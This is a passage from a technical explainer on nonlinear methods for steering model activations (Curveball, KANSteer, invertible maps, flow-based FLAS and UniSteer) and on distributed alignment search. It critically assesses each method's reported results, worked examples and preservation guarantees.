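Fitting a spline also requires labelled averages and a known order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, remove the need for labelled averages by computing geodesics, which are shortest paths under a chosen measure of length. The shortest path is a straight line if length is measured the same way everywhere, but it bends to follow the data if steps count as longer where natural activations are rare. They report that the method reached the target class on all four arithmetic tasks in their benchmark,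 but its paths were more natural than the baselines' only when there were fewer possible outputs.

### Curveball steering

Most steering datasets have only two classes, with nothing in between to fit a curve through. Raval and colleagues designed Curveball for this case. It moves activations along a straight line in new coordinates, which corresponds to a curve in activation space.

The one-dimensional example with class 0 at ±1 and class 1 at ±3 shows why new coordinates might help. The class means are equal, so their difference gives no steering vector. If we add x² as a second coordinate, the class means along it are 1 and 9, which gives a direction from class 0 to class 1.

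An activation with 2,000 entries has about two million squares and pairwise products, so computing them all would be expensive. A polynomial kernel avoids this. It is the function

k(x, y) = (x·y + c)^p,

where p is 2 or 3 and c is a constant. The result equals the inner product of two expanded vectors that contain all the products, but the calculation uses only the original vectors. For single numbers with p = 2 and c = 1, k(x, y) = x²y² + 2xy + 1. This is the inner product of (x², √2x, 1) and (y², √2y, 1).

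Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same in the expanded space, using only the inner products. Raval and colleagues keep the top 20 directions, so their feature map φ turns each activation h into 20 numbers. They then steer as follows:

1. Compute φ for the training activations, average the results within each class, and subtract one average from the other.
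2. Scale this difference to length one, giving a direction ẑ.
3. For each new token, compute φ(h) and shift it to φ(h) + αẑ.
4. Use an approximate inverse ψ to turn the shifted coordinates back into an activation.
5. Add the residual h − ψ(φ(h)), which is the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates fail to reproduce.

Altogether, h becomes

h + ψ(φ(h) + αẑ) − ψ(φ(h)).

The fourth step runs into the pre-image problem, which is that most points in the expanded space don't correspond to any activation. In the example, x = 1 has coordinates x² = 1 and √2x = 1.41. A shift of 8 along the first coordinate gives (9, 1.41). No number has these coordinates, because x² is 9 only when x is 3 or −3, and √2x is 1.41 only when x is 1. The number whose coordinates are closest is about 2.89. If we start from x = −1, the same shift leads to about −2.89.

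One shift in the new coordinates therefore moves two activations in opposite directions, and both end up near class 1. Adding a fixed vector can't do this, but MiMiC, the covariance-matching map from Singh and colleagues, does it by multiplying by 3, with no kernel needed.

Raval and colleagues describe two approximate inverses. For synthetic data, they average the training activations, giving the most weight to those whose coordinates are closest to the target. For language models, they describe a regression from coordinates back to activations, but say the weighted average was more stable for steering.

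Using a weighted average with positive weights guarantees a limit on how far the edit can move an activation. Such an average always lies in the convex hull of the training activations. The edit is the difference between two of these averages, so it can't move an activation further than the greatest distance between two training activations, however large α is. A fixed vector has no such limit, and in general neither does the regression.

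### How well Curveball works

Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on synthetic data whose curvature they could control. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, where κ is the curvature, and projected the points into 512 dimensions. They then steered with strengths from 0 to 20 and measured how close the points came to the target class's mean and how far they ended up from nearby training points.

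Curveball and linear steering performed similarly when κ was below 2. Above about 8, linear steering pushed points far away from the data. Above 10, Curveball's points stayed about three times closer to the data than those from linear steering. Curveball was competitive or better on distance to the target in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and strength.

The test changes the relative size of the steering step along with curvature. As κ rises from 0.1 to 20, the sphere's radius falls from 100 to 0.5, but the range of strengths stays the same, so a given linear step is 200 times longer relative to the radius in the most curved setting than in the flattest. A fixed vector would overshoot badly at that length even if the data were flat, while the weighted average keeps Curveball from overshooting. A fairer test would scale the strength to the distance between the classes.

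The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steered at layer 10, and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, steered at layer 22. Four of the eight concepts were behaviours in multiple-choice questions, scored by the percentage-point rise in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. The other four were traits of free text, scored by the rise in a rating from 0 to 100 by another language model. The linear baseline was a difference-of-means vector scaled to length one.

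| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

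Raval and colleagues describe Curveball's advantage as consistent, but on Llama each method wins four of the eight comparisons, and linear steering is far ahead for rudeness and humour. On Phi, Curveball wins six, linear steering wins one, and they tie on excitement. The most striking result is for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, which rises 93.4 points with Curveball and 2.1 with linear steering. On Llama, linear steering does better for corrigibility, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the concept alone.

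At layer 10 of the Llama model, Curveball tended to move an activation further when its paired target was further away for self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. For corrigibility the correlation was −0.42, and for the four traits it was at most 0.14. This pattern roughly matches where Curveball did well on Llama. Some of the gain might therefore come from adjusting the distance moved, which steering along a fixed direction could also do with an input-dependent strength.

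### A learned curve for images

Intermediate values are easier to study in images, because researchers can prompt an image generator for them directly. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted text-to-image models for five ordered values of each concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily for hair. These models turn random noise into an image in one or more steps. Using the same noise for all five prompts kept much of the rest of the image the same.

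They then measured how far the intermediate activations lay from the straight line between the two extremes, on a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). Every intermediate value scored above 0.4, and most above 0.7. Butt and colleagues interpret this as at most 30% of the movement lying along the line, which doesn't fit with scores as low as 0.4. Still, the intermediate values are clearly some distance from the line.

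Their method, KANSteer, learns two functions. The encoder e turns an activation into a single number, its position along the concept. The curve γ turns a position back into a point in activation space. Training pairs up activations xᵢ and xⱼ that come from the same noise but have different attribute values, and fits the functions so that γ(e(xⱼ)) − γ(e(xᵢ)) is close to xⱼ − xᵢ. A penalty discourages positions that are out of order. To steer, KANSteer changes h to

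h + γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h)).

This has the same form as Curveball's edit but uses one coordinate instead of twenty. On the unit circle, e(h) would be the angle z and γ(z) would be (cos z, sin z). Steering (1, 0) by 45 degrees adds (−0.29, 0.71), which gives (0.71, 0.71). Steering (0, 1) by the same 45 degrees adds (−0.71, −0.29), because the added vector depends on the starting position.

If the curve is a straight line, it has the form γ(z) = a + zw for some fixed vectors a and w. The edit then adds

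[a + (z + α)w] − [a + zw] = αw.

The starting position z cancels, so every activation moves by the same vector. Ordinary steering is therefore a special case of KANSteer.

The name comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build functions out of learned one-variable curves. Here γ consists of 3,072 such curves, one for each entry of the activation, and a person could plot any of them against the position z. The activation is the update that one layer produces for one patch of the image. Butt and colleagues fitted γ at one layer of FLUX.1-schnell, an image model, and applied the edit from that layer onwards, rescaling it for each layer.

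The paper compares KANSteer with a fixed direction fitted to the same data. Directional CLIP measures whether the image changes in the way the text describes. FID measures how far the steered images as a group are from images made by prompting for the attribute. The last measure is the share of the actual changes in activations that the fitted line or curve fails to explain.

| Measure | Fitted values | Fixed direction | KANSteer |
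|---|---|---|---|
| Directional CLIP (higher is better) | all five | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| FID (lower is better) | all five | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Unexplained change (lower is better) | all five | 0.619 | 0.467 |
| Directional CLIP | first three | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| FID | first three | 89.1 | 61.7 |
| Unexplained change | first three | 0.694 | 0.547 |

These scores come from new random starting points, which matters because a curve can always fit its training data at least as well as a line. The lower half of the table is a harder test, because the fit used only the first three values while the steering covered all five. KANSteer did worse there than when fitted to all five values, but it kept its lead. The lead was largest for hair, where the predicted changes had an average cosine of 0.88 with the actual ones, compared with 0.20 for the fixed direction.

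Butt and colleagues also observed that under linear steering an image kept its original attribute at first, then jumped to the target. This is weaker evidence of curvature than the better fit to held-out activations, because Gupta and colleagues saw jumps even when they steered along a curve.

### Whether curvature is the problem

Raval and colleagues argue that the activation spaces of language models are curved. They train several variational autoencoders, which compress each activation into a short code and decode it again. For a pair of activations, they find the path between the two codes along which the decoded activation travels the least distance. They divide the length of this path by the straight-line distance between the codes to get a distortion ratio. They interpret a ratio of 1 as flat, and they find many ratios well above 1, with different distributions for different concepts.

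High or varied ratios don't show that the activations are curved, because the ratio divides a distance in activation space by a distance between codes, and the two are in different units. Suppose a decoder multiplies every code by 3 and places the result on a flat plane. The ratio is then 3 for every pair of codes, although nothing is curved. If the decoder instead leaves one axis of the code alone and stretches the other by 5, the ratio varies between 1 and 5 depending on the direction, and the plane is still flat.

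Such a mismatch of scale is likely, because training pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution whatever the scale of the activations. Raval and colleagues don't correct for it in their appendix, where they define the ratio in the same way and rescale neither distance. They also say that their method lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree. This can raise the ratio further, even without any curvature.

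Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would fix the units problem. A flat surface would then give 1 at any scale. A quarter of a circle would give 1.57 / 1.41 = 1.11, and two opposite points on a circle would give 1.57, the maximum for a shortest path on a circle. Until someone reports this version, the current ratio is poor evidence that language-model activations are curved enough to matter for steering.

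A simpler statistic predicts much of the variation in how well linear steering works. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* uses a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. For the four toy texts, the steering vector (3, 4) has squared length 25 and the variance within each class is 2, so the ratio is 25 / (2 + 2) = 6.25. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, defined as how quickly the model's preference for the target answer grows with steering strength.

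The same study estimated the intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired activations, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. Its correlation with steerability was only 0.16 to 0.39, depending on the model, and fell to 0.07 after the researchers controlled for the layer. This suggests that complicated geometry isn't the main reason linear steering fails, although intrinsic dimension doesn't measure curvature, since a circle and a straight line both have dimension one.

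In synthetic data where every feature was a straight direction, the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the estimated vector matched the true one (rank correlation 0.91). Poor estimates can therefore make steering unreliable even when features are straight, and better data might fix this with less effort than a curve would.

However, curvature could also lower the signal-to-noise ratio. On the weekday circle, the seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so a difference-of-means vector for "one day later" would have length zero, and there would be no signal even without noise. The existing correlations come from a single linear method, so they can't separate the two explanations. Doing so would require measuring both curvature and class separation on the same datasets, then checking whether curved steering helps most where curvature is high.

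### Curves on the four checks

KANSteer is the easier of the two methods to interpret. A person can say that an image moved from position 0.2 to 0.5 along a curve for hair curliness, and can look at the curve to see what lies between. But these numbers have no natural unit. If we replaced every position z with z³ and adjusted γ to match, the curve, the fit to the data and the order of the positions would stay the same, but a shift of 0.3 would move an activation by a different amount. The order of positions is therefore meaningful, but which point counts as halfway depends on the numbering the network happened to learn.

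Curveball also has a single strength, but it is a distance along one direction in a 20-dimensional space of polynomial features. The direction and length of the resulting move in activation space differ for each activation, so a person has to compute them each time. Someone who knows only the strength can tell little about the edit beyond its target class.

Neither method guarantees erasure or aims for it. For example, rotating every point on the circle by 45 degrees leaves two classes as easy to tell apart as before.

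Both methods add back whatever the coordinates failed to capture. This guarantees that the activation is unchanged at zero strength, because the two terms cancel however poor the inverse is, but at other strengths the edit can still destroy information. Suppose that activations are single numbers, that e(h) = h, and that the learned curve levels off at 3, so γ(z) is z up to 3 and 3 after that. With α = 1, activations of 2 and 2.5 both move to 3, and an activation of 3 doesn't move, so later layers can't distinguish the three. An invertible change of coordinates for the whole space would prevent this.

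Neither method guarantees how the model will behave. Even a perfect curve at one layer wouldn't guarantee this, as the seven steps in the weekday experiment illustrate.

KANSteer's formula implies that an edited activation stays on the curve if the original lies exactly on it and the encoder finds its position z correctly. In that case h = γ(z), and the edit moves it to γ(z + α). If the encoder is also correct at the new point, steering by −α restores the original. Real activations don't lie exactly on the curve, since each contains the rest of the image as well as the concept. A weaker version of this result would need only the changes between attribute values to follow the curve, but on new images in the main test, the curve left 47% of those changes unexplained.

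## Editing through invertible maps and flows

Curveball and KANSteer describe an activation with a few new coordinates that capture only part of it, so both methods have to add the rest back after the edit. An invertible map has as many coordinates as the activation and loses nothing, since each point in the new coordinates corresponds to exactly one activation.

### Steering as a shift of one coordinate

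Adding a vector already has this form. In the example with cheerful and gloomy texts, adding v = (3, 4) took the activation (2, 1) to (5, 5). We can get the same result in three steps:

1. Describe the activation by how far it extends along u = (0.6, 0.8) and along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). This gives (2, −1).
2. Add 5, the length of v, to the first number. This gives (7, −1).
3. Convert back to the original coordinates. This gives (5, 5).

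In symbols, let W be the matrix whose rows are the two directions, and let e = (1, 0). Then

h + αu = W⁻¹(Wh + αe).

Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, replaces the matrix W with an invertible nonlinear map f, so that h becomes

f⁻¹(f(h) + αe).

Suppose f(x, y) = (x, y − x²), whose inverse takes (a, b) to (a, b + a²). To edit the activation (1, 1), we compute f(1, 1) = (1, 0), add 1 to the first coordinate to get (2, 0), and apply the inverse to get (2, 4). Adding the vector (1, 0) directly would give (2, 1). The second coordinate of f is the height above the parabola y = x², so the edit keeps each activation at the same height above the parabola. The vector it adds therefore depends on the activation, and is (1, 3) at (1, 1) but (1, −1) at (−1, 1).

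A nonlinear map doesn't always produce a nonlinear edit. Here the shift changes (x, y) to (x + 1, y + 2x + 1), which is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. With x³ in place of x², the edit would add 3x² + 3x + 1 to y, which no fixed matrix and vector can do. Setting the first coordinate to a chosen value, instead of shifting it, is nonlinear even with the parabola. Setting it to 2, for example, gives (2, y − x² + 4).

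### Networks that run backwards

An ordinary neural network can send two activations to the same output, in which case it has no inverse. Two designs rule this out.

The first design uses residual blocks, which compute f(h) = h + g(h) for a small network g. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two activations. If L is below 1, f always maps different activations to different outputs, because two activations could share an output only if their values of g were as far apart as the activations themselves.

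To invert the block at an output z, one starts with a guess for h and repeatedly replaces it with z − g(h). Each round multiplies the error by at most L. For example, if g(h) = ½ sin h and z = 2, a starting guess of 2 gives 1.545, then 1.500, then settles at 1.501. If L reaches 1, inversion can fail completely. For instance, g(h) = −h makes f(h) zero for every activation. Kim uses a chain of such blocks called an i-ResNet, a design by Behrmann and colleagues.

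The second design uses coupling blocks. A coupling block splits the activation into two halves, leaves the first half alone, and shifts and rescales the second half by amounts that it computes from the first. Since the first half doesn't change, one can recompute these amounts and undo the change. The network that computes them doesn't need an inverse, so it can be as complicated as one likes. The map (x, y − x²) is a coupling block that leaves x alone and shifts y by −x². The next block swaps the roles of the halves.

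Residual blocks also limit how far an edit can move an activation. With one block, a shift of α in the new coordinates moves the activation by at least α/(1 + L) and at most α/(1 − L), which is between 0.67α and 2α when L = ½. These limits multiply with each block, so with ten blocks they are 0.02α and 1,024α, too wide to be useful. Coupling blocks have no such limit in general. In the example with x³, the same shift moves an activation further as x grows.

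### What invertibility guarantees

Shifting one coordinate of f(h) by α leaves all the others unchanged. Because f is invertible, a shift by −α restores the original activation, and two different activations never map to the same edited activation. This is a complete preservation guarantee, which KANSteer lacked, but it also means that a shift cannot erase information from the activation.

The guarantee holds for every invertible f, even one with random weights, so it can't establish which quantities, if any, the model uses. For example, suppose an edit changes the first coordinate of f from 1 to 2 and holds the second exactly constant. If f is (x, y), (x, y − x²) or (x, y − x³), the edit moves the point (1, 1) to (2, 1), (2, 4) or (2, 8), respectively. All three guarantees are correct, but they concern different quantities.

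The edits are harder to interpret, as they were with Curveball. A person can say that the first coordinate rose by 1 and the rest stayed the same, but they have to run the network f and its inverse to find out how this changed the activation.

### Fitting the map to data

*Beyond Linear Activation Steering* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method, INNSteer, trains a small invertible network to map activations into a space where classes of behaviour are easier to control linearly. It then adds a steering vector in that space and maps the result back through the exact inverse. Nguyen and Le report that INNSteer controls behaviour better than linear, transport-based and nonlinear baselines across several model families, model sizes, behavioural traits and safety benchmarks, while largely preserving fluency.

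A coordinate can separate two classes well even if the model doesn't use it. Like a difference-of-means vector, it may track another difference between the classes, such as length, and the map's exact inverse doesn't prevent this.

In *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*, Lee (2026) also fits a map without classes, for simulated robots whose controllers learned by imitating expert demonstrations. Lee replayed the demonstrations of one task and collected about 27,000 activations with 512 entries each. Only 29 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. But when Lee split the activations into eight clusters and fitted 29 directions to each, the subspaces differed by 44.7 degrees on average. This suggests that the main directions vary across the activation space, although even activations lying near a single flat subspace would give angles above zero, because the weaker directions are hard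 to estimate from one cluster.

Lee's map uses coupling blocks, and fitting it gives each new coordinate i a variance aᵢ. The edit multiplies each coordinate by aᵢ / (aᵢ + β), where β sets the strength. With β = 1, a coordinate with variance 9 keeps 90% of its value, while one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. The aim is to remove deviations that the demonstrations never contained and keep the variation the robot needs. No multiplier is zero, so the edit is invertible in exact arithmetic.

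When Lee added noise to the robots' observations and tuned β for each task, the edit raised the success rate by 3.7 to 12.0 percentage points on four tasks. On the one task where Lee compared coordinate systems, the nonlinear coordinates did better than principal components, whether the edit shrank the weak coordinates or deleted them.

Lee also points out that the data don't determine the scale of the coordinates. If we double a coordinate and quadruple its variance, the map fits the data equally well, but the edit changes. At β = 1, a coordinate with variance 1 keeps half its value, but after doubling it has variance 4 and keeps 80%. Lee settles the scale by penalising maps that stretch or compress distances. How strongly the edit acts on each coordinate therefore depends partly on the penalty, much as the halfway point on KANSteer's curve depended on an arbitrary numbering.

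### Interchange interventions

One can test whether the later layers use a coordinate by changing it and observing the output. An interchange intervention does this by running the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copying part of the internal state from the source run into the base run. It then checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the network computes

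H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right for all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that H₁ stores the first input and H₂ the second.

In this example, the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the hypothesis is right, copying H₁ from the source makes the first input true as well, so the network should output "true". But H₁ is 0.60 in the source run and H₂ is 0.94 in the base run. They add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

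Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the hypothesis. Copying H₁ fails for only this one of the 16 pairs of base and source, so the accuracy is 94%. Even a network that always answered "false" would get 75%.

H₁ and H₂ are the network's two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each mixes both inputs. Rotating them back separates the inputs, giving Y₁ = x₁ and Y₂ = x₂. If we copy Y₁ instead of H₁ and then reapply the 20-degree rotation, all 16 tests match.

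### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues find such rotations with distributed alignment search. A researcher writes a hypothesis as a small algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The search then runs many interchange interventions and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.

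They first tested it on a network that receives four objects and decides whether the two pairs are either both equal or both unequal. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, C) is false because only the second pair does. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. In the first layer, the best rotation reached 100% accuracy, while a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%. These scores come from the same interventions that the search used for training.

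Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the coordinates for "the first pair matches" instead stored the identities of the objects. If they did, a second rotation should have separated out the first object. It reached only about 50%, which is chance, so the label seems right.

The same check gave a different answer for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found coordinates that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" in 100% of interchange tests. But a second rotation split these coordinates into one part for each word's identity, with up to 98% accuracy. Perfect interchange accuracy was therefore not enough to justify labeling the coordinates as entailment, because they stored the identities of the two words, and later layers could work out the entailment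 from those.

Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. In small networks, the search couldn't raise the accuracy. The accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because such a large space contains some random structure that happens to fit. Even a rotation can therefore produce a match unrelated to what a network has learned.

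Interchanging a single coordinate is a form of steering. If r is a direction of length one, copying the coordinate along r from source to base changes h_base to

h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] r,

as *Parasite Features* (2026) derives for any orthogonal map. This is ordinary addition along r with a strength that depends on the pair.

The formula reads and writes along the same direction, which can produce a false match. Suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for one class and +1 for the other but has no effect on later layers. Suppose also that the second entry is 0 for every real input but would strongly affect those layers if it changed. With r = (0.71, 0.71), base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0), the edit gives (0, 1), so it reads the class from the first entry and writes it into the second. The output may then change just as the hypothesis predicts, although neither entry carries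 class information to the output on real inputs.

Geiger and colleagues note that their definitions also work for nonlinear maps that are invertible and differentiable. Kim applies them to such a map, f, by setting α to the difference between the source's and the base's coordinates under f. With the parabola map, base (1, 1) and source (3, 5), the edit takes x = 3 from the source and keeps the base's height of 0 above the parabola, which gives (3, 9).

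On two language models, Kim trained a nonlinear map with interchange interventions and applied it at a single site. The map succeeded where a linear map trained the same way failed, mainly at the middle layers. A match with a hypothesis becomes easier to find as the map becomes more flexible, and an unrestricted invertible map can match almost any hypothesis.

### From coordinate shifts to flows

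No invertible map turns "one day later" on the weekday circle into a shift of one coordinate by a fixed amount α. Seven days after Monday is Monday again, so seven shifts would have to bring an activation back to its starting point. They add up to a shift of 7α, which does that only if α is zero.

A flow can go round a circle. It is the motion given by a differential equation

dh/dt = v(h),

where v assigns a velocity to every point. The edit lets the activation move with this velocity for a time T. On a circle around the origin, the velocity v(x, y) = (−y, x) points along the circle everywhere, and letting each weekday move for T = 2π/7 takes it to the next. If v is the same everywhere, the activation travels in a straight line to h + Tv, which is ordinary steering with strength T.

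Computers usually follow a flow in small steps. In each of the N steps of Euler's method, the computer calculates the activation's current velocity and moves the activation at that velocity for a time T/N. Adding a steering vector is a single Euler step.

The parabola edit is also a flow, with velocity (1, 2x), because the parabola has slope 2x. Starting from (1, 1) with T = 1, more steps bring the result closer to the exact answer:

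| Euler steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3) |
| 2 | (2, 3.5) |
| 3 | (2, 3.67) |
| 10 | (2, 3.9) |
| exact flow | (2, 4) |

If v is smooth and doesn't grow too fast, exactly one path passes through each point, so running the equation backwards returns every activation to its starting point. An exact flow therefore guarantees complete preservation, just as a coordinate shift does.

Approximating a flow with Euler steps can make it non-invertible. With v(h) = −h, the exact flow shrinks activations toward zero without reaching it, so it can always be reversed. But a single Euler step with T = 1 maps every activation to h − h = 0, and the original can't be recovered. Each Euler step has the form of a residual block, h + (T/N)v(h), so it is guaranteed to be invertible when T/N times the Lipschitz constant of v is below 1.

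### One flow for thousands of concepts

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS (flow-based activation steering), which trains a single velocity network that takes a plain-language description of the concept as input. The velocity also depends on the activation, the time and, through an attention layer, the activations of earlier tokens. The velocity network for Gemma-2-2B-IT, a language model with about two billion parameters, has 98 million parameters.

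Each training example consists of a prompt, a concept and a response that shows the concept. FLAS edits the activations at layer 20 with three Euler steps, and training reduces the language model's prediction error on the response. A second term in the loss pushes the velocities for different concepts apart. The time T varies between 0.5 and 2 during training so that an engineer can later adjust the steering strength by changing T.

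Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench, a benchmark of concepts described in words. Another language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any rating is low. The baselines include asking for the concept in the prompt, HyperSteer (a network that generates a steering vector from the description) and ReFT-r1 (a small learned edit for each concept).

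| Method | 2B model, training concepts | 2B model, new concepts | 9B model, training concepts | 9B model, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on this benchmark. Its lead is large on the smaller model but only 0.022 for new concepts on the larger one. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval for FLAS on the smaller model runs from 0.968 to 1.060. The benchmark's creators never published their list of new concepts, so Jin and colleagues drew their own 100 and took the baseline scores from earlier papers. A difference of 0.022 could easily come from the choice of concepts.

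On new concepts with the smaller model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one Euler step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three. More steps, up to ten, made no significant difference. One step already beats prompting and scores far higher than a fixed vector, so most of the gain seems to come from fitting the edit to the input and training it on the text it produces, and a smaller part from taking several steps. Extra steps give the activation a curved path, but they also add computation by passing it through the same network repeatedly.

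The paths bend. In a version with ten steps, the later steps pointed in similar directions (cosines above 0.7), but the early steps pointed in different directions from the later ones (cosines below 0.25). Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that common assumptions about the geometry of activations are incomplete. But only the end of the path enters the next layer of the language model, and training rewards a good endpoint regardless of the path. The bend may therefore come from the velocity network and have little to do with the shape of natural activations.

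FLAS also does not inherit the preservation guarantee of an exact flow. At T = 2 with three steps, a Lipschitz constant below 1.5 would guarantee that the edit is invertible, but neither term of the loss enforces that bound. Stronger steering lowers quality somewhat. At T = 4, twice the maximum used in training, the rating for showing the concept rose to 1.33 on the smaller model, and fluency was 0.85 out of 2.

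FLAS is less readable than its description in words suggests, because the description gives only the aim of the edit. The change to the activations varies from token to token. Within the same text, the changes for two tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, so no single direction summarises them.

### Running a flow backwards and forwards

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the reversibility of flows for the edit itself. Its velocity network is trained by flow matching to turn random noise into activations that fit a description. Each training example mixes a noise vector a₀ with a real activation a₁ to get (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁, and the network learns to predict the velocity a₁ − a₀ from the mixture, the time t and the description. Following the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 then produces an activation typical of the description.

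To edit an activation with strength λ, UniSteer runs the flow backwards from t = 1 to t = 1 − λ, conditioned on a description of the current behaviour. It then runs the flow forwards to t = 1, conditioned on a description of the desired behaviour.

Suppose each activation is a single number, and activations from gloomy and cheerful texts are normally distributed with means of 2 and 7 and a standard deviation of 1. At full strength, the edit maps a gloomy activation of 3 back to a noise value of 1 and then forward to 8. The activation starts one unit above the gloomy mean and ends one unit above the cheerful mean, so in this case the edit just adds the difference of means. At half strength (λ = ½), the activation moves to 4.46, which is only 29% of the full movement. A larger λ therefore moves the activation further, but not in proportion to λ.

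Shi and colleagues trained one velocity network for each of three language models and compared it with baselines that must be fitted separately for each behaviour. CAA adds a difference of mean activations, RepE finds directions with methods such as principal component analysis, LoReFT learns a low-rank edit, and ODESteer also follows a differential equation. The tests covered character traits such as sycophancy (Persona), truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA), and ten concepts from AxBench.

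| Test and model | Unedited | CAA | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, Llama-3.2-1B | 19.4 | 67.3 | 33.7 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 72.0 |
| Persona, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.1 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 54.7 | 47.7 | 77.7 |
| Persona, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 80.7 | 36.7 | 42.8 | 11.7 | 81.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 56.7 | 55.0 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 71.4 |
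| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| AxBench, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| AxBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| AxBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

UniSteer comes first in six of the nine rows, which is impressive for a single network. Its lead on Persona is less clear than it looks, because adding a fixed vector does almost as well on the largest model. The Persona score also counts only responses that the judge rated above 40 for coherence, so incoherent responses don't lower a method's score. Shi and colleagues haven't yet tested long texts, long conversations or multi-step reasoning, where damage to unrelated information would be most likely to show.

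Combining requirements was harder. On prompts with ten constraints each, the unedited models had satisfaction rates between 5.0% and 10.4%. UniSteer raised these by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

Shi and colleagues also use UniSteer to classify text. They run an activation backwards and then forwards under the description "toxic", do the same under "non-toxic", and choose the description that restores the activation more closely. On ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, the method chose correctly 80% to 85% of the time.

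UniSteer's classifier works only because the computer solves the flow's equation approximately, with an error that depends on the description. If the flow were inverted exactly, every description would restore the activation perfectly. Edits use the same approximate solution, so even an edit from a description to itself, which should change nothing, can alter the activation.

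## Why an unrestricted map can explain anything

Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activations to match the network to a hypothesis. Replacing the rotation with a flexible nonlinear map lets the search find variables that lie along curves, but it also makes false matches easier to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with an unrestricted map, a perfect match exists for practically any hypothesis that agrees with the network's ordinary answers. This matters for steering because "raise coordinate 1 by 2" is a readable edit only if coordinate 1 means something, and researchers often treat a perfect match as evidence that it does.

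### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. It treats a hypothesis as an algorithm, a set of variables computed in order from the inputs to the output. For a network that answers "true" only if both its inputs are true, one possible algorithm copies the first input into a variable v, then answers "true" if v and the second input are both true.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some invertible map, called an alignment map, turns activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable v. Changing those coordinates must affect the network's output exactly as changing v affects the algorithm's output. In the version researchers test, the new values always come from running the network on some input. Interchange intervention accuracy estimates how closely the network meets the definition.

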